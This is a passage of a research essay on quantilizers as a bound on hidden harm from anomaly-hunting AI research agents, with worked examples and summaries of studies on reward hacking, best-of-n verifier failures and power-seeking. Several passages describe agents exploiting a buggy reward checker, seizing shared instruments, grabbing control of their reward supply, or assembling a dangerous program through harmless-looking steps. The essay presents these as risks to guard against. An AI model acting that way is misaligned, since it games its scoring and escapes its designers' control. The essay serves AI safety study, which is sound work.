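The ceiling compounds to (1/q)^T for harm that depends on a whole sequence of choices, as when choices that are harmless on their own do damage in combination. In the earlier example of a million experiments, each accident came from a single experiment, so the expected number of accidents was at most 1/q times the human number. The same bound holds whenever a programme's hidden harm is the sum of the harms from separate decisions.

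Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each scored between 0 and 1, and people's scores are spread evenly over that range. A stepwise agent with q = 1/8 always scores at least 0.875 on both, which people do only once in 64 tries. If some harm occurs only when both scores are that high, the agent causes it 64 times as often as people do. A whole-plan agent with the same q draws from all pairs of scores that add up to at least 1.5, and causes the harm only eight times as often as people do. Its average total score is lower, at 1.67 against the stepwise agent's 1.88. With q lowered to 1/64, it would have the same ceiling as the stepwise agent on how much more often than people it could cause a harm, and would score slightly more on average.

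With more decisions, the effect can be far larger. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute, where a human trader would be equally likely to do either. Another computer records each trade as a one or a zero, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. The program is never more than twice as likely as a human to make a given trade, but its trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI system, a sequence that human traders would produce with a probability of 2 to the power of minus 1,000,000. A designer who assumed that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each trade would expect at most twice the human level.

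A stepwise agent that ranked each trade by its immediate profit would not write this code, because one program's trades are no more profitable than another's. To write it, the agent would have to rank each trade by what the finished sequence would achieve. So how extraordinary a plan the agent can assemble depends partly on how far into the future its utility function counts outcomes. In research, the agent may not need to look far ahead. Each helpful choice in the five-decision example was worth a point by itself, so even a short-sighted agent would identify the contaminant without aiming to.

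### Keeping to the plan

A whole-plan quantilizer keeps its guarantee only if it doesn't choose a new plan partway through. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a similar difficulty for agents that maximize a quantile of their possible results, such as the median. The later part of the best plan for a whole task may not be the best plan for the time remaining. The agent can adopt the best initial plan and never deviate from it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Or it can work out a new best plan at every step, even if the result is worse for the task as a whole. A whole-plan quantilizer is a different kind of agent but faces the same choice. If it draws a new plan after every observation, it becomes a stepwise quantilizer.

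Its designers could cause this unintentionally. Suppose the laboratory draws a one-month plan with q = 0.1, looks at the results and repeats this each month. After a year and twelve draws, the ceiling is a trillion. A fresh draw seems especially reasonable after an unexpected result, although a complete plan would already have included a response to it.

Commitment is not enough if the task is long and the plan has to succeed. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) describes a toy agent that must place a number of Lego bricks in a row while a human operator is present. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly one with probability 1/4, or does nothing. It also has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of pressing a button that kills the operator and places a normal brick. Kwa considers only the runs where the agent completes the row. This amounts to a whole-plan quantilizer whose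 q is the share of plans that succeed, and Kwa asks how long the row must be before the operator probably dies.

If both kinds of brick are acceptable, the chance of the button being pressed is about two in 10²⁰ at each successful step, so the operator is more likely than not to survive until the row reaches about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bricks.

But suppose the operator rejects wobbly bricks, so that each brick takes two bits of selection while the operator is alive and one bit after the operator's death. Pressing the button takes about 66 bits, but it saves one bit on each later brick. On these figures, the operator probably dies if the row has 65 or more bricks. At 65 bricks, only about two plans in 10³⁹ succeed, so a q small enough to guarantee success gives no protection against an event with a chance of one in 10²⁰. A rare shortcut that makes every later step slightly easier becomes more likely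 as a programme gets longer, even if the agent chooses its whole plan at the start.

### Building a plan piece by piece

Whole-plan quantilizers are also hard to build. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers in general as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and listing every complete research plan is impossible. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes generating the plan one action at a time without changing the distribution it comes from. The agent draws each action with the probability that a whole-plan quantilizer would assign it after the actions already drawn. Gillen argues that this will resemble quantilizing each action separately when the actions affect the hidden cost independently, and quantilizing over combinations of actions when they do not.

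In the five-decision example, a whole-plan agent with q = 0.1 makes the first helpful choice 38 per cent of the time. If it does, it makes the second 26 per cent of the time. After two helpful choices, it makes each remaining one only 10 per cent of the time, as a researcher would. Any plan with two helpful choices is in the top tenth, so the agent merely imitates people for the rest of the month. A stepwise agent would select from the top tenth again at each decision.

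A commenter on Gillen's post objected that plans made of individually likely actions may still be unlikely as a whole. Splitting the distribution exactly would avoid this, but the commenter suspected that exact splits are rare. Gillen conceded that the final distribution might be hard to split, but expected the base distribution to be easy to split approximately, in many ways. Gillen hoped to prove that some of these approximations would leave q unchanged or nearly unchanged, but had not yet worked on a proof.

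An approximation can be exactly right about each of the five decisions taken separately and still be badly wrong about all five together. Suppose it makes each helpful choice 38 per cent of the time, which is the correct average, but treats the choices as independent. It then makes all five about 0.8 per cent of the time, when the correct figure is 0.01 per cent. This raises the ceiling from 10 to about 800.

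Gillen also suggested a remedy called rejection sampling, in which the agent generates plans by the approximate method, then discards some at random so that the remaining plans have the correct frequencies. In this example it would keep every plan with exactly two helpful choices, but only about six in a thousand of the plans with all five. It would keep nearly half of its plans overall, so the correction would not require much computation. However, the agent has to work out a whole plan before it can decide whether to discard it, and it has to know how likely people are to follow that plan from beginning to end.

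Splitting a plan works best when its parts are largely independent. A laboratory can probably treat the calibration of its plate reader and the choice of a second enzyme separately. The decisions that follow an anomaly are harder to separate, because the laboratory usually chooses each test based on the result of the last one.

### Limiting how often the agent is in each state

Kosoy's extension of quantilization to Markov decision processes takes a different approach to long programmes. It compares how often the agent and a human are in each state of the world. For a policy π, let Z_π(s) be the probability of finding the agent in state s at a random time, where earlier times may count for more. Let Z_σ(s) be the same probability for the human policy, σ. Kosoy's agent chooses the policy that maximizes

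(average reward under π) − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states)

The second term is the largest possible average of a hidden penalty. This penalty depends on the state, and Kosoy assumes that it averages at most 1 under human behaviour. By the same reasoning as in Taylor's bound, its average under π is then at most the largest ratio. The factor η converts the penalty into units of reward. If designers set η to the average amount by which their utility function overestimates the true utility of human behaviour, the agent maximizes a guaranteed minimum for its policy's average true utility.

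Suppose the state in the five-decision example records which helpful choices the agent has made so far, and the agent earns points only if it makes all five. Humans reach that final state once in 100,000 tries, so an agent that always reaches it has a ratio of 100,000. With η = 0.01 points, the second term is 1,000. The agent pursues the discovery every time if it is worth more than 1,000 points, and otherwise no more often than humans do. If the discovery is worth 2,000 points, the guaranteed minimum is 1,000. A stepwise quantilizer doesn't compare the discovery's value with this term, because it uses only the five separate ratios of ten.

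The agent doesn't need to search through every possible plan. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that an algorithm can find the policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the resulting policy may have to choose at random in some states.

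The guarantee covers harm that depends on a sequence of choices only if the state records that sequence. In the trading example, the state would have to include the whole file of ones and zeros, which has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible contents, so even an algorithm that is efficient for its number of states would be useless. The basic version also requires a complete model of how the world changes from state to state, and Kosoy left the case of an unknown process for later work. This restriction is awkward for research on anomalies, because an anomaly is often the first sign that the model is wrong.

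### One scientist's month or a field's decade

Every ceiling in these examples is a multiple of what humans would do, so it also depends on which humans the designers have in mind, and over what period. Gillen suggests thinking of a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions as roughly as intelligent as one human in 1,000, but warns against trusting the comparison too far. The comparison suits a whole-plan agent best, because that agent draws from the best thousandth of complete human plans. A stepwise agent takes each decision from the best thousandth of people at that point, who may be different people each time, so over a month it may work in a way that no human ever has.

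Real researchers' choices are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose 1 per cent of researchers are so curious that they make each of the five helpful choices 90 per cent of the time, and the others make each one about 9 per cent of the time. On average, one researcher in ten still makes each helpful choice, but one in 170 makes all five, because most of the curious ones do. A whole-plan agent with q = 0.1 could then identify the contaminant 6 per cent of the time, instead of the 0.01 per cent it could reach if the choices were independent. If its designers had looked only at how people make each decision separately, they would have underestimated how often people make all five helpful choices by a factor of nearly 600.

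The choice of period and group can matter even more. In the earlier case of independent decisions, a researcher makes all five helpful choices once in 100,000 tries. If 10,000 groups each try once, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 9.5 per cent. If each group tries ten times over a decade, the chance is 63 per cent. A sequence that is very rare for one researcher is then more likely than not to occur somewhere in the field, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the whole field's decade as its base distribution could bring it about every time.

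Whether this is reasonable depends on how much of the field's work the agents are doing. If designers run enough agents to do the work of 10,000 groups for a decade, the field's record is a fair comparison, and they wouldn't need to loosen the rule for each agent. A hundred thousand separate runs of the whole-plan agent with q = 0.1 would identify the contaminant ten times on average, while the same number of human attempts would do so once. But if one agent in one laboratory is compared with the field's whole decade of work, anything that some group does in most decades counts as ordinary, including the field's worst accidents. An accident with a chance of one in 100,000 per attempt would also have a 63 per cent chance over the decade, so the ceiling would no longer limit it.

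The history of discovery gives some support to the larger baseline. Penicillin became a drug through the work of two laboratories about ten years apart, and Penzias and Wilson needed a remark from a colleague to learn what they had found. One scientist's month would hardly ever contain either sequence. But base distributions for longer periods are much harder to estimate. If a sequence occurs once in 100,000 researcher-months, designers would need comparable records of more than 8,000 researcher-years, on average, to see it once.

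An agent with one scientist's month as its baseline can still contribute to a longer programme. It can report an anomaly and leave the next decision to someone else, as Fleming in effect did. The agent's own selection ends with the report if a human makes that decision. If another quantilizer with its own allowance makes it, the factors multiply again. Five agents with q = 0.1, each responsible for one of the five decisions, would identify the contaminant every time, even though each agent can raise the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of ten.

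## Whether selecting promising anomalies also selects for harm

A quantilizer that draws from the most promising 1% of its anomalies can do at most 100 times as much hidden harm as the technicians it imitates. The actual amount depends on which anomalies cause the harm.

If no action straddles the cutoff, the agent takes every action in the top fraction q exactly 1/q times as often as people do, and takes no others. Let s be the share of the technicians' expected hidden cost that comes from that top fraction. Then

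agent's hidden cost ÷ technicians' hidden cost = s/q

The ratio reaches 1/q only when s is 1, meaning all the technicians' hidden harm comes from the anomalies the agent ranks highest. In the table, the agent again has 1,000 anomalies that technicians would pursue equally often. The last two columns give the agent's hidden harm as a multiple of the technicians'.

| Where the technicians' hidden cost comes from | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
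|---|---|---|
| All anomalies equally | 1 | 1 |
| Only the most promising 10%, evenly | 10 | 10 |
| Only the most promising 1% | 10 | 100 |
| Half from the most promising 1%, half from all anomalies equally | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| Only the less promising half | 0 | 0 |

If hidden harm is unrelated to how promising an action is, it stays at the human level, however small q is. If all of it lies in the most promising 1 per cent of actions, an agent with q = 0.01 raises it a hundredfold, the maximum possible for that q. If only half of it lies there, the agent still raises it at least fiftyfold.

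Hidden harm can also change gradually with apparent promise. Suppose apparent promise follows a bell curve and each extra standard deviation doubles the expected hidden harm. An agent with q = 0.01 then does about five times as much hidden harm as the technicians. If each standard deviation multiplies the harm by ten, the agent does about 49 times as much. If each one halves the harm, the agent does about an eighth as much.

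Designers who knew where the harm was could avoid it. If all of it came from the top 1 per cent of anomalies, they could exclude those and let the agent draw from the next 9 per cent. The ceiling on hidden cost would be about 11 times the human level, but the actual hidden cost would be zero. The agent would also lose its ten most promising anomalies. Usually, though, designers won't know where the harm is, because they can't work out s from q and records of past investigations contain few examples of rare harms.

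### Choosing what to study

Taylor's stock-market maximizer could cause a crash because it makes money through trades that move prices. An agent investigating why the control well failed has no similar need to affect the outside world. It repeats assays, changes the solvent and books a mass spectrometer, much as it would for any other anomaly. The hidden cost of a month's work comes from things such as spills and other people's lost instrument time, and depends more on the agent's methods than on which anomaly it studies. Promise and hidden cost are nearly unrelated in that case, so the first row of the table applies.

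Following up an odd result is also ordinary behaviour. The scientists Dunbar recorded did so with 69 per cent of their unexpected results. A base distribution estimated from the behaviour of such scientists would include many of these follow-ups, along with their usual precautions.

Most bad choices of subject would also do little damage. If an agent spends a month on an anomaly that turns out to be caused by a bad cable, its designers can see that the month was wasted. Wasted effort matters, but it is not the kind of unlisted harm that the safety bound is meant to limit.

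This argument is strongest when designers apply selection only to the choice of anomaly. The agent could draw its anomaly from the top hundredth, then copy technicians' methods without selection. If the choice of anomaly doesn't affect the danger, hidden harm stays at the human level. If the agent also draws each method from the top tenth, the disruptive methods return, because cancelling other groups' bookings raises the chance of finding an explanation whichever anomaly it chose.

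### When promise and danger rise together

In some subjects that are dangerous in themselves, the size of an effect contributes to both its promise and its danger. A reaction that releases far more heat than theory predicts is promising for the same reason that it might injure someone. A new way to alter cells could lead to a treatment or a poison. An agent that ranks anomalies by promise in these subjects will therefore also tend to rank them by danger.

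Suppose that ten of the 1,000 anomalies are powerful new effects. A month's work on one of them has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, compared with 0.01 per cent for any other anomaly. A technician who picks an anomaly at random has about a 0.06 per cent chance of an accident, and the ten powerful effects account for 83 per cent of that risk. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks all ten at the top has a 5 per cent chance, about 83 times the technician's.

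An agent with poorer judgement would be safer. If only two of its top ten anomalies were powerful effects, its chance of an accident would be about 1 per cent, or 17 times the human level. Better judgement brings the agent closer to its ceiling because the powerful effects it has learned to recognize also cause the accidents.

But the better agent also studies powerful effects 100 times as often as a technician does. It causes one accident for every 20 powerful effects it investigates, while technicians cause one for about every 17, because they also have accidents while studying unimportant anomalies. If society is going to investigate these effects anyway, selection brings the dangers sooner without making each investigation more dangerous. It may also bring them to a laboratory whose designers expected the human accident rate.

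An agent may also discover a flaw in its own scoring. For example, an automatic checker might give it credit for each explanation but, because of a bug, accept any explanation of data from one old plate reader. The agent would notice that odd results from this reader are unusually easy to explain. That is itself an anomaly, and pursuing it would earn the agent more credit than pursuing any other. The case resembles the household robot that gets its maximum reward by standing in the shower, except that here the agent finds the flaw through ordinary curiosity about its data.

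If technicians would pursue this anomaly as often as any other, an agent with q = 0.01 would pursue it one time in ten, and an agent with q = 0.001 would pursue it every time. But most technicians who found the bug would report it. If only one in 100,000 would spend a month exploiting it, an agent with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 1,000, so the base distribution gives real protection. But reporting the bug earns no credit, so the quantilizer will probably drop that response, as it earlier dropped asking a senior colleague. The designers may then have to find the bug themselves.

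### The best-looking of 1,000 anomalies

Errors in ordinary measurements can also make an anomaly look promising. Suppose the agent sees each anomaly's true value plus some noise, and both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apparent values then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best-looking of 1,000 anomalies scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Since true value and noise vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score. The best-looking anomaly therefore has a true value of about 2.3 on average.

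This shortfall is an example of the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* explains the term with auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. The winner's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide to quality once people or machines optimize for it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list Goodhart's law among the problems of "robust delegation", in which an agent builds a more intelligent successor to help it pursue its goals. The designers of an anomaly-hunting quantilizer face a similar problem, because they rely on its scores to decide what is worth studying.

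With noise of this kind, selecting more strongly still raises true value, though only half as fast as apparent value. An agent that knows about the noise can halve every score, which corrects its expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking changes only if some anomalies are noisier than others. A score of 3 with a noise level of 1 implies a true value of about 1.5, while a score of 6 with a noise level of 3 implies only about 0.6.

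The winner's curse weakens the case for accepting a high ceiling on hidden harm. Designers might allow an agent ten bits of selection because they expect a discovery worth 4.6. The discovery will be worth only 2.3 on average, but the ceiling will still be about 1,000 times the human level.

### Errors with heavy tails

The outlook is much worse when a few errors are very large. Suppose ten of the 1,000 anomalies come from gross equipment faults, whose noise has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, and everything else stays the same.

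| How the agent chooses | Apparent value | True value | Apparent value with ten gross faults | True value with ten gross faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the best tenth | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| From the best hundredth | 3.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| The single best | 4.6 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 0.2 |

With the gross faults included, the best-looking anomaly is a fault about 98 per cent of the time. It scores far higher than it did without them but is worth almost nothing. An agent that draws at random from the top-scoring 1 per cent does much better, because about six in ten of those anomalies are free of gross faults. Random choice mattered in the safety bound because it limits the worst case, and here it also helps the agent find valuable anomalies.

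A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Bailey's survey suggests that scientific errors are often heavy-tailed, because measurements of the same quantity differ by more than five standard deviations far more often than they would under a bell curve. A search for anomalies concentrates on these extreme values.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied an AI system that maximizes a learned reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from a base model. They proved that if the error in the reward is light-tailed, loosening the penalty allows the best policies to achieve arbitrarily high true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can obtain arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the base model.

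The earlier example of an agent that copies people except for one rare action shows how this can happen. The agent takes that action one time in a hundred, and its divergence from human behaviour is tiny. But if an error gives the action a score of a billion, the agent's average score is about ten million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might also rank the action first, but it can take it at most 100 times as often as people do.

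Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may be different, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. A laboratory instrument seems more likely than those models to produce heavy-tailed errors.

Errors can also win without heavy tails, provided they vary more than real effects do. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score better on average but wrong answers vary more, taking a few more samples helps at first. With enough samples, some wrong answer will score higher than every right one. For scores that follow bell curves, the crossover comes at roughly

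n* = exp((μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²))

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and r and w stand for right and wrong.

The same reasoning applies to real effects and errors among anomalies. Suppose real effects score 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while errors score 0 on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the best error outscores the best real effect only after about 66 million anomalies. With a standard deviation of 2, this takes about 90 anomalies, and with a standard deviation of 3, about three. The formula ignores the rarity of real effects, which would make the crossover come sooner. A laboratory with 2,000 anomalies could therefore be far short of the crossover or well past it, depending on whether the standard deviation of its errors is 1.5 or 2.

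Yano and colleagues checked whether real scores have this pattern. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They therefore propose a rule that splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and stops sampling when the low group's wider spread suggests that more samples would do harm. For the reward model they tested most closely, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where heavy selection had been reducing it. They studied only problems with checkable answers, and an unexplained anomaly has no such answer until someone has investigated it.

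### Tests with quantilizers and faulty rewards

Carey's experiments show that a score can relate to its hidden effects differently in an optimizer's behaviour than in a human's. The table lists each task's faulty reward and what the optimizer did with it.

| Task | The faulty reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | Being further to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
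| Hopping robot | Leaning forward at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Pinball | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers learned by imitating the human-controlled runs that scored highest on the faulty reward. The hopping robot had 3,835 human-controlled runs, so the quantilizer with q = 0.01 imitated about the top 38. The robot tended to hop better in runs where it leaned further forward. Selecting for lean therefore also selected for good hopping, which explains why this quantilizer beat plain imitation.

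The optimizer leaned further than in any of the human runs and fell over. Leaning was a good sign only within the range of human behaviour. A quantilizer needs the relation to hold only within that range, which helps explain why the quantilizers beat the optimizers on all three tasks.

Within human behaviour, higher scores need not go with better results on the objective, which may be why the quantilizers did not beat imitation on the other two tasks. But Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from only a sample of human runs and imitated even those imperfectly, so poor learning could also explain the result. The tasks are also much simpler than research, and the agents in them didn't choose what to investigate.

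Researchers have much more evidence about best-of-n. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported the pattern in which true quality rises and then falls for imperfect reward models in 2023. More recent studies clarify when it occurs and what reduces it.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a small language model generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly on three sets of problems. For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a score that favours typical answers.

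| Problem set | Best result at any number of samples | Result at 512 samples | Result at 512 samples, favouring typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 |

To measure how typical an answer is, the researchers trained a second network to predict part of the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike those in its training data. Some learning agents use this kind of error as a curiosity bonus, because it leads them to unfamiliar situations, but the researchers used it as a penalty. The network was trained only on GSM8K answers, yet the method also worked on the other two sets.

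This remedy is awkward for an agent that looks for anomalies, because a penalty on everything unfamiliar would protect it from faulty scores but also push Fleming's plate down the list. Designers could instead penalize only unfamiliar plans and not unfamiliar observations, which fits the quantilizer's distinction between actions and observations. However, the agent would still have to estimate how promising a familiar plan is after an unfamiliar observation, and that estimate may be wrong for the same reason the reward models' scores were.

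Stronger selection doesn't always end up lowering true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under certain conditions that best-of-n meets, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or reverse once in either direction. In one of the paper's experiments, the reward model disagreed with true quality only on the top-scoring 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, a method that drew among them at random, with a carefully tuned preference for high scores, achieved 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n.

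Most of these experiments measured lower quality, which in a laboratory would mean wasted months. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also measured safety. A simulated robot had to complete tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate, without breaking safety rules, such as not touching a nearby human hand. At each decision, the robot's control model proposed up to 75 movements, and a verifier chose one after predicting how safe and useful each would be. The researchers added errors to the verifier's predictions and ran 60 task settings ten times each.

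| Verifier | Movements considered | Tasks completed safely | Runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Flawed (average of three kinds of error) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, selection with a flawed verifier made the robot slightly safer, which supports the view that the ceiling is often far above the actual harm. But the verifier's errors removed most of the benefit of a perfect verifier and made some tasks more dangerous. When the robot placed a banana, four of the ten runs with 5 candidates broke a rule, compared with eight of the ten runs with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked out this task because it showed the effect clearly.

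The most worrying result is that the safety check failed more often when there were more candidates. The researchers tested a rule that rejected every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe, using 40 of the task settings and one of the three kinds of error. The rule still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. More candidates gave it more chances to find a movement that was dangerous but looked both safe and useful. No filter that relies on the same predictions can remove such movements. Similarly, a research agent that uses one model to judge both the promise and the danger of its anomalies will tend to select those where the model is wrong about both.

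Choosing at random among high-scoring movements helped in some settings. For one kind of error, it raised safe completion from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent and cut rule-breaking from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent. In one respect, the study is a mild test of hidden harm, because its verifier was meant to predict safety, whereas a quantilizer's utility function leaves out hidden harm altogether.

### Goals that favour more control

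Promise and danger may also go together for a general reason. Some discoveries, such as a cheap new source of energy or a way to take over other people's computers, would be useful for almost any purpose. They would therefore rank highly under many different utility functions, and would also give whoever controls them power over others.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For any utility function, they consider all the versions made by swapping its values among the outcomes. They prove that if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, the versions that make the decision-maker favour the larger set outnumber those that make it favour the smaller set by at least n to one. Staying alive and keeping control of resources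 usually leave more outcomes within reach, so most versions make the decision-maker favour them.

The result covers maximizers, best-of-n with uniform sampling and even agents that minimize utility. It also covers quantilizers, but only if their base distribution is uniform over the available options. Taylor's design bases that distribution on human behaviour instead, which can reverse the conclusion.

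Suppose an investigation has four possible outcomes. The agent can reach one of them with its own equipment, but can reach the other three only by first taking control of all the shared instruments in the building. Four different values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. With a uniform base distribution and q = 0.25, the agent always pursues the outcome with the highest value, so it takes control of the instruments in 18 of the 24 cases.

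Now suppose that 97 per cent of technicians would stay with their own equipment and 1 per cent would pursue each of the other three outcomes. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then takes control of the instruments at most 30 per cent of the time, even if those three outcomes rank highest, so in all 24 cases it is more likely to stay with its own equipment. But with q = 0.01, it again pursues the top-ranked outcome every time, and so takes control in 18 cases. The human base distribution prevents the tendency to take control only if the agent selects mildly enough.

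Turner and Tadepalli say their theorems don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world. Counting versions of a utility function also doesn't show how often designers would choose each one. They add that retargetability seems less concerning, but is also less useful, when it applies to an agent's actions rather than to final outcomes. An agent that only chooses which anomaly to study, and leaves the use of its findings to people, is closer to the less worrying case.

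The protection in the four-outcome example comes from knowing that 97 per cent of technicians would leave the shared instruments alone. If an anomaly were so strange that the designers could not estimate this figure and gave all four options equal weight instead, the theorem would apply to their quantilizer.

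## Acting after an observation no human has made

Designers cannot look up how technicians respond to something no technician has seen. Suppose the agent runs an ordinary assay and the solvent in the failed control well starts to glow. The glow uses up none of the agent's selection allowance, but the agent's next choice requires a new set of human shares, and the laboratory's records contain no glowing wells. The designers must use a model to predict what technicians would do. The safety bound then limits the probability of each action to 1/q times its predicted share, which may be far from 1/q times its true share.

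### Where the human shares come from

Designers would probably get the shares from a generative model, which learns to produce outputs like those in its training data. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. In the laboratory, the designers would give the model the history up to the glow and sample what a technician does next. According to the post, building a quantilizer this way probably gains little, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

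A very accurate model causes a different problem. With enough information about one technician, it may predict with near certainty that she will repeat the assay. The quantilizer then has almost no other actions to draw from and can do little but imitate her. A less accurate model spreads its predictions over more actions, but the spread may reflect the learning algorithm more than the technician's behavior.

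Differences between people partly solve this, since 1,000 technicians won't all do the same thing even if each is perfectly predictable. Designers could also create variety for a single person by changing the circumstances of the prediction. People often miss a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they rejected it. So the designers could predict what the technician would do if her options came in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if she had just thought of a random word. Some of these changes would spoil the prediction. For example, a warmer room would lead to a worse decision about whether to wear a jacket.

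Another option is to define the base distribution without reference to humans, giving each action more weight the less it would change the agent's ability to pursue other goals. This still works after an observation no human has made, such as a glowing well. But the bound would then be a multiple of the average hidden cost under an artificial distribution, and nobody knows from experience what that cost is.

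### Ignorance that looks like variety

Suppose a model predicts that a technician who sees the glow is equally likely to repeat the assay or to seal the room. Half of technicians might do each, or they might all do the same thing and the model has too little data to determine which. More data would remove the uncertainty only in the second case, but the quantilizer receives a probability of 50 per cent for each action in both cases.

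A model's ignorance is more dangerous when it leads the model to assign probability to actions that people would almost never take. Suppose 50 actions are possible after the glow, and one of them is to mix ten litres of the glowing solvent to see whether it gets brighter. Only one technician in a million would do this, but it scores highest on the agent's utility function. The model's prediction is a weighted average of the true human frequencies and a uniform guess over all 50 actions. The table shows the effect of giving the guess more weight.

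| Weight on the uniform guess | Model's probability of mixing ten litres | Quantilizer's probability, q = 0.01 | Multiple of the true human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2% | 20,000 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 100,000 |
| 50% | 1% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The designers set q to 0.01 and expect a ceiling of 100 times the human rate, but only the first row respects it. If γ̂(a) is the model's probability for an action and γ(a) is the true human one, the bound becomes

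Q(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q = (1/q) × (γ̂(a)/γ(a)) × γ(a)

The ceiling grows by however much the model overestimates the action. If the guess has a weight of 5 per cent, the model overestimates the ten-litre mixture a thousandfold.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to what people do, but only slightly for giving some to what they never do. A model that puts 1 per cent of its probability on such actions increases its average log loss on human behaviour by only about 0.015 bits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of the same asymmetry in terms of KL divergence. The humans' divergence from the model and the agent's divergence from the model can both be small while the agent's divergence from the humans is infinite.

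### Why a careful imitator leaves room for an optimizer

Cohen and colleagues then show that the problem persists even if the imitator reasons perfectly from its evidence. Their imitator considers, in effect, every computer program that might describe how humans choose their actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight. The imitator increases the weight of programs that predict the recorded human actions well, and it makes its own prediction by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

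A separate agent maximizes a utility function, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues assume that the utility function is imperfect and that coming close to its maximum would be unacceptably risky. For example, an agent might permanently secure the highest possible reward by taking control of whatever supplies it.

Now something unprecedented happens, such as the glow. For every program that describes human behaviour, there is a twin that behaves identically until the first glow and afterwards pursues the agent's utility function as well as it can. The twin is longer by at most

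L = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. K(U) covers the utility function, and K(E) covers recognizing the event. K(vξ) covers the product of the target utility v and the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. This number lets the twin stop its search once it has found a good enough policy. The constant d covers the search procedure.

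Before the glow, each twin made exactly the same predictions as its original, so no record of human behaviour, however long, could reduce the twin's weight relative to the original's. When the glow appears, the twins together hold at least 2⁻ᴸ of the total weight. The agent can then behave like a twin for the rest of its lifetime with a total penalty of at most L bits, even if no human would behave that way.

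The total number of bits required doesn't depend on how long the agent acts. If L were 200 and the agent took a million further actions, the average would be 0.0002 bits per action. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small, about the length of the code for a tree search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But such a program would probably take hundreds or thousands of bits, so the theorem raises no concern about an agent with a lifetime limit of ten bits.

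More training data raises the penalty only by making the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time despite their developers' enormous datasets.

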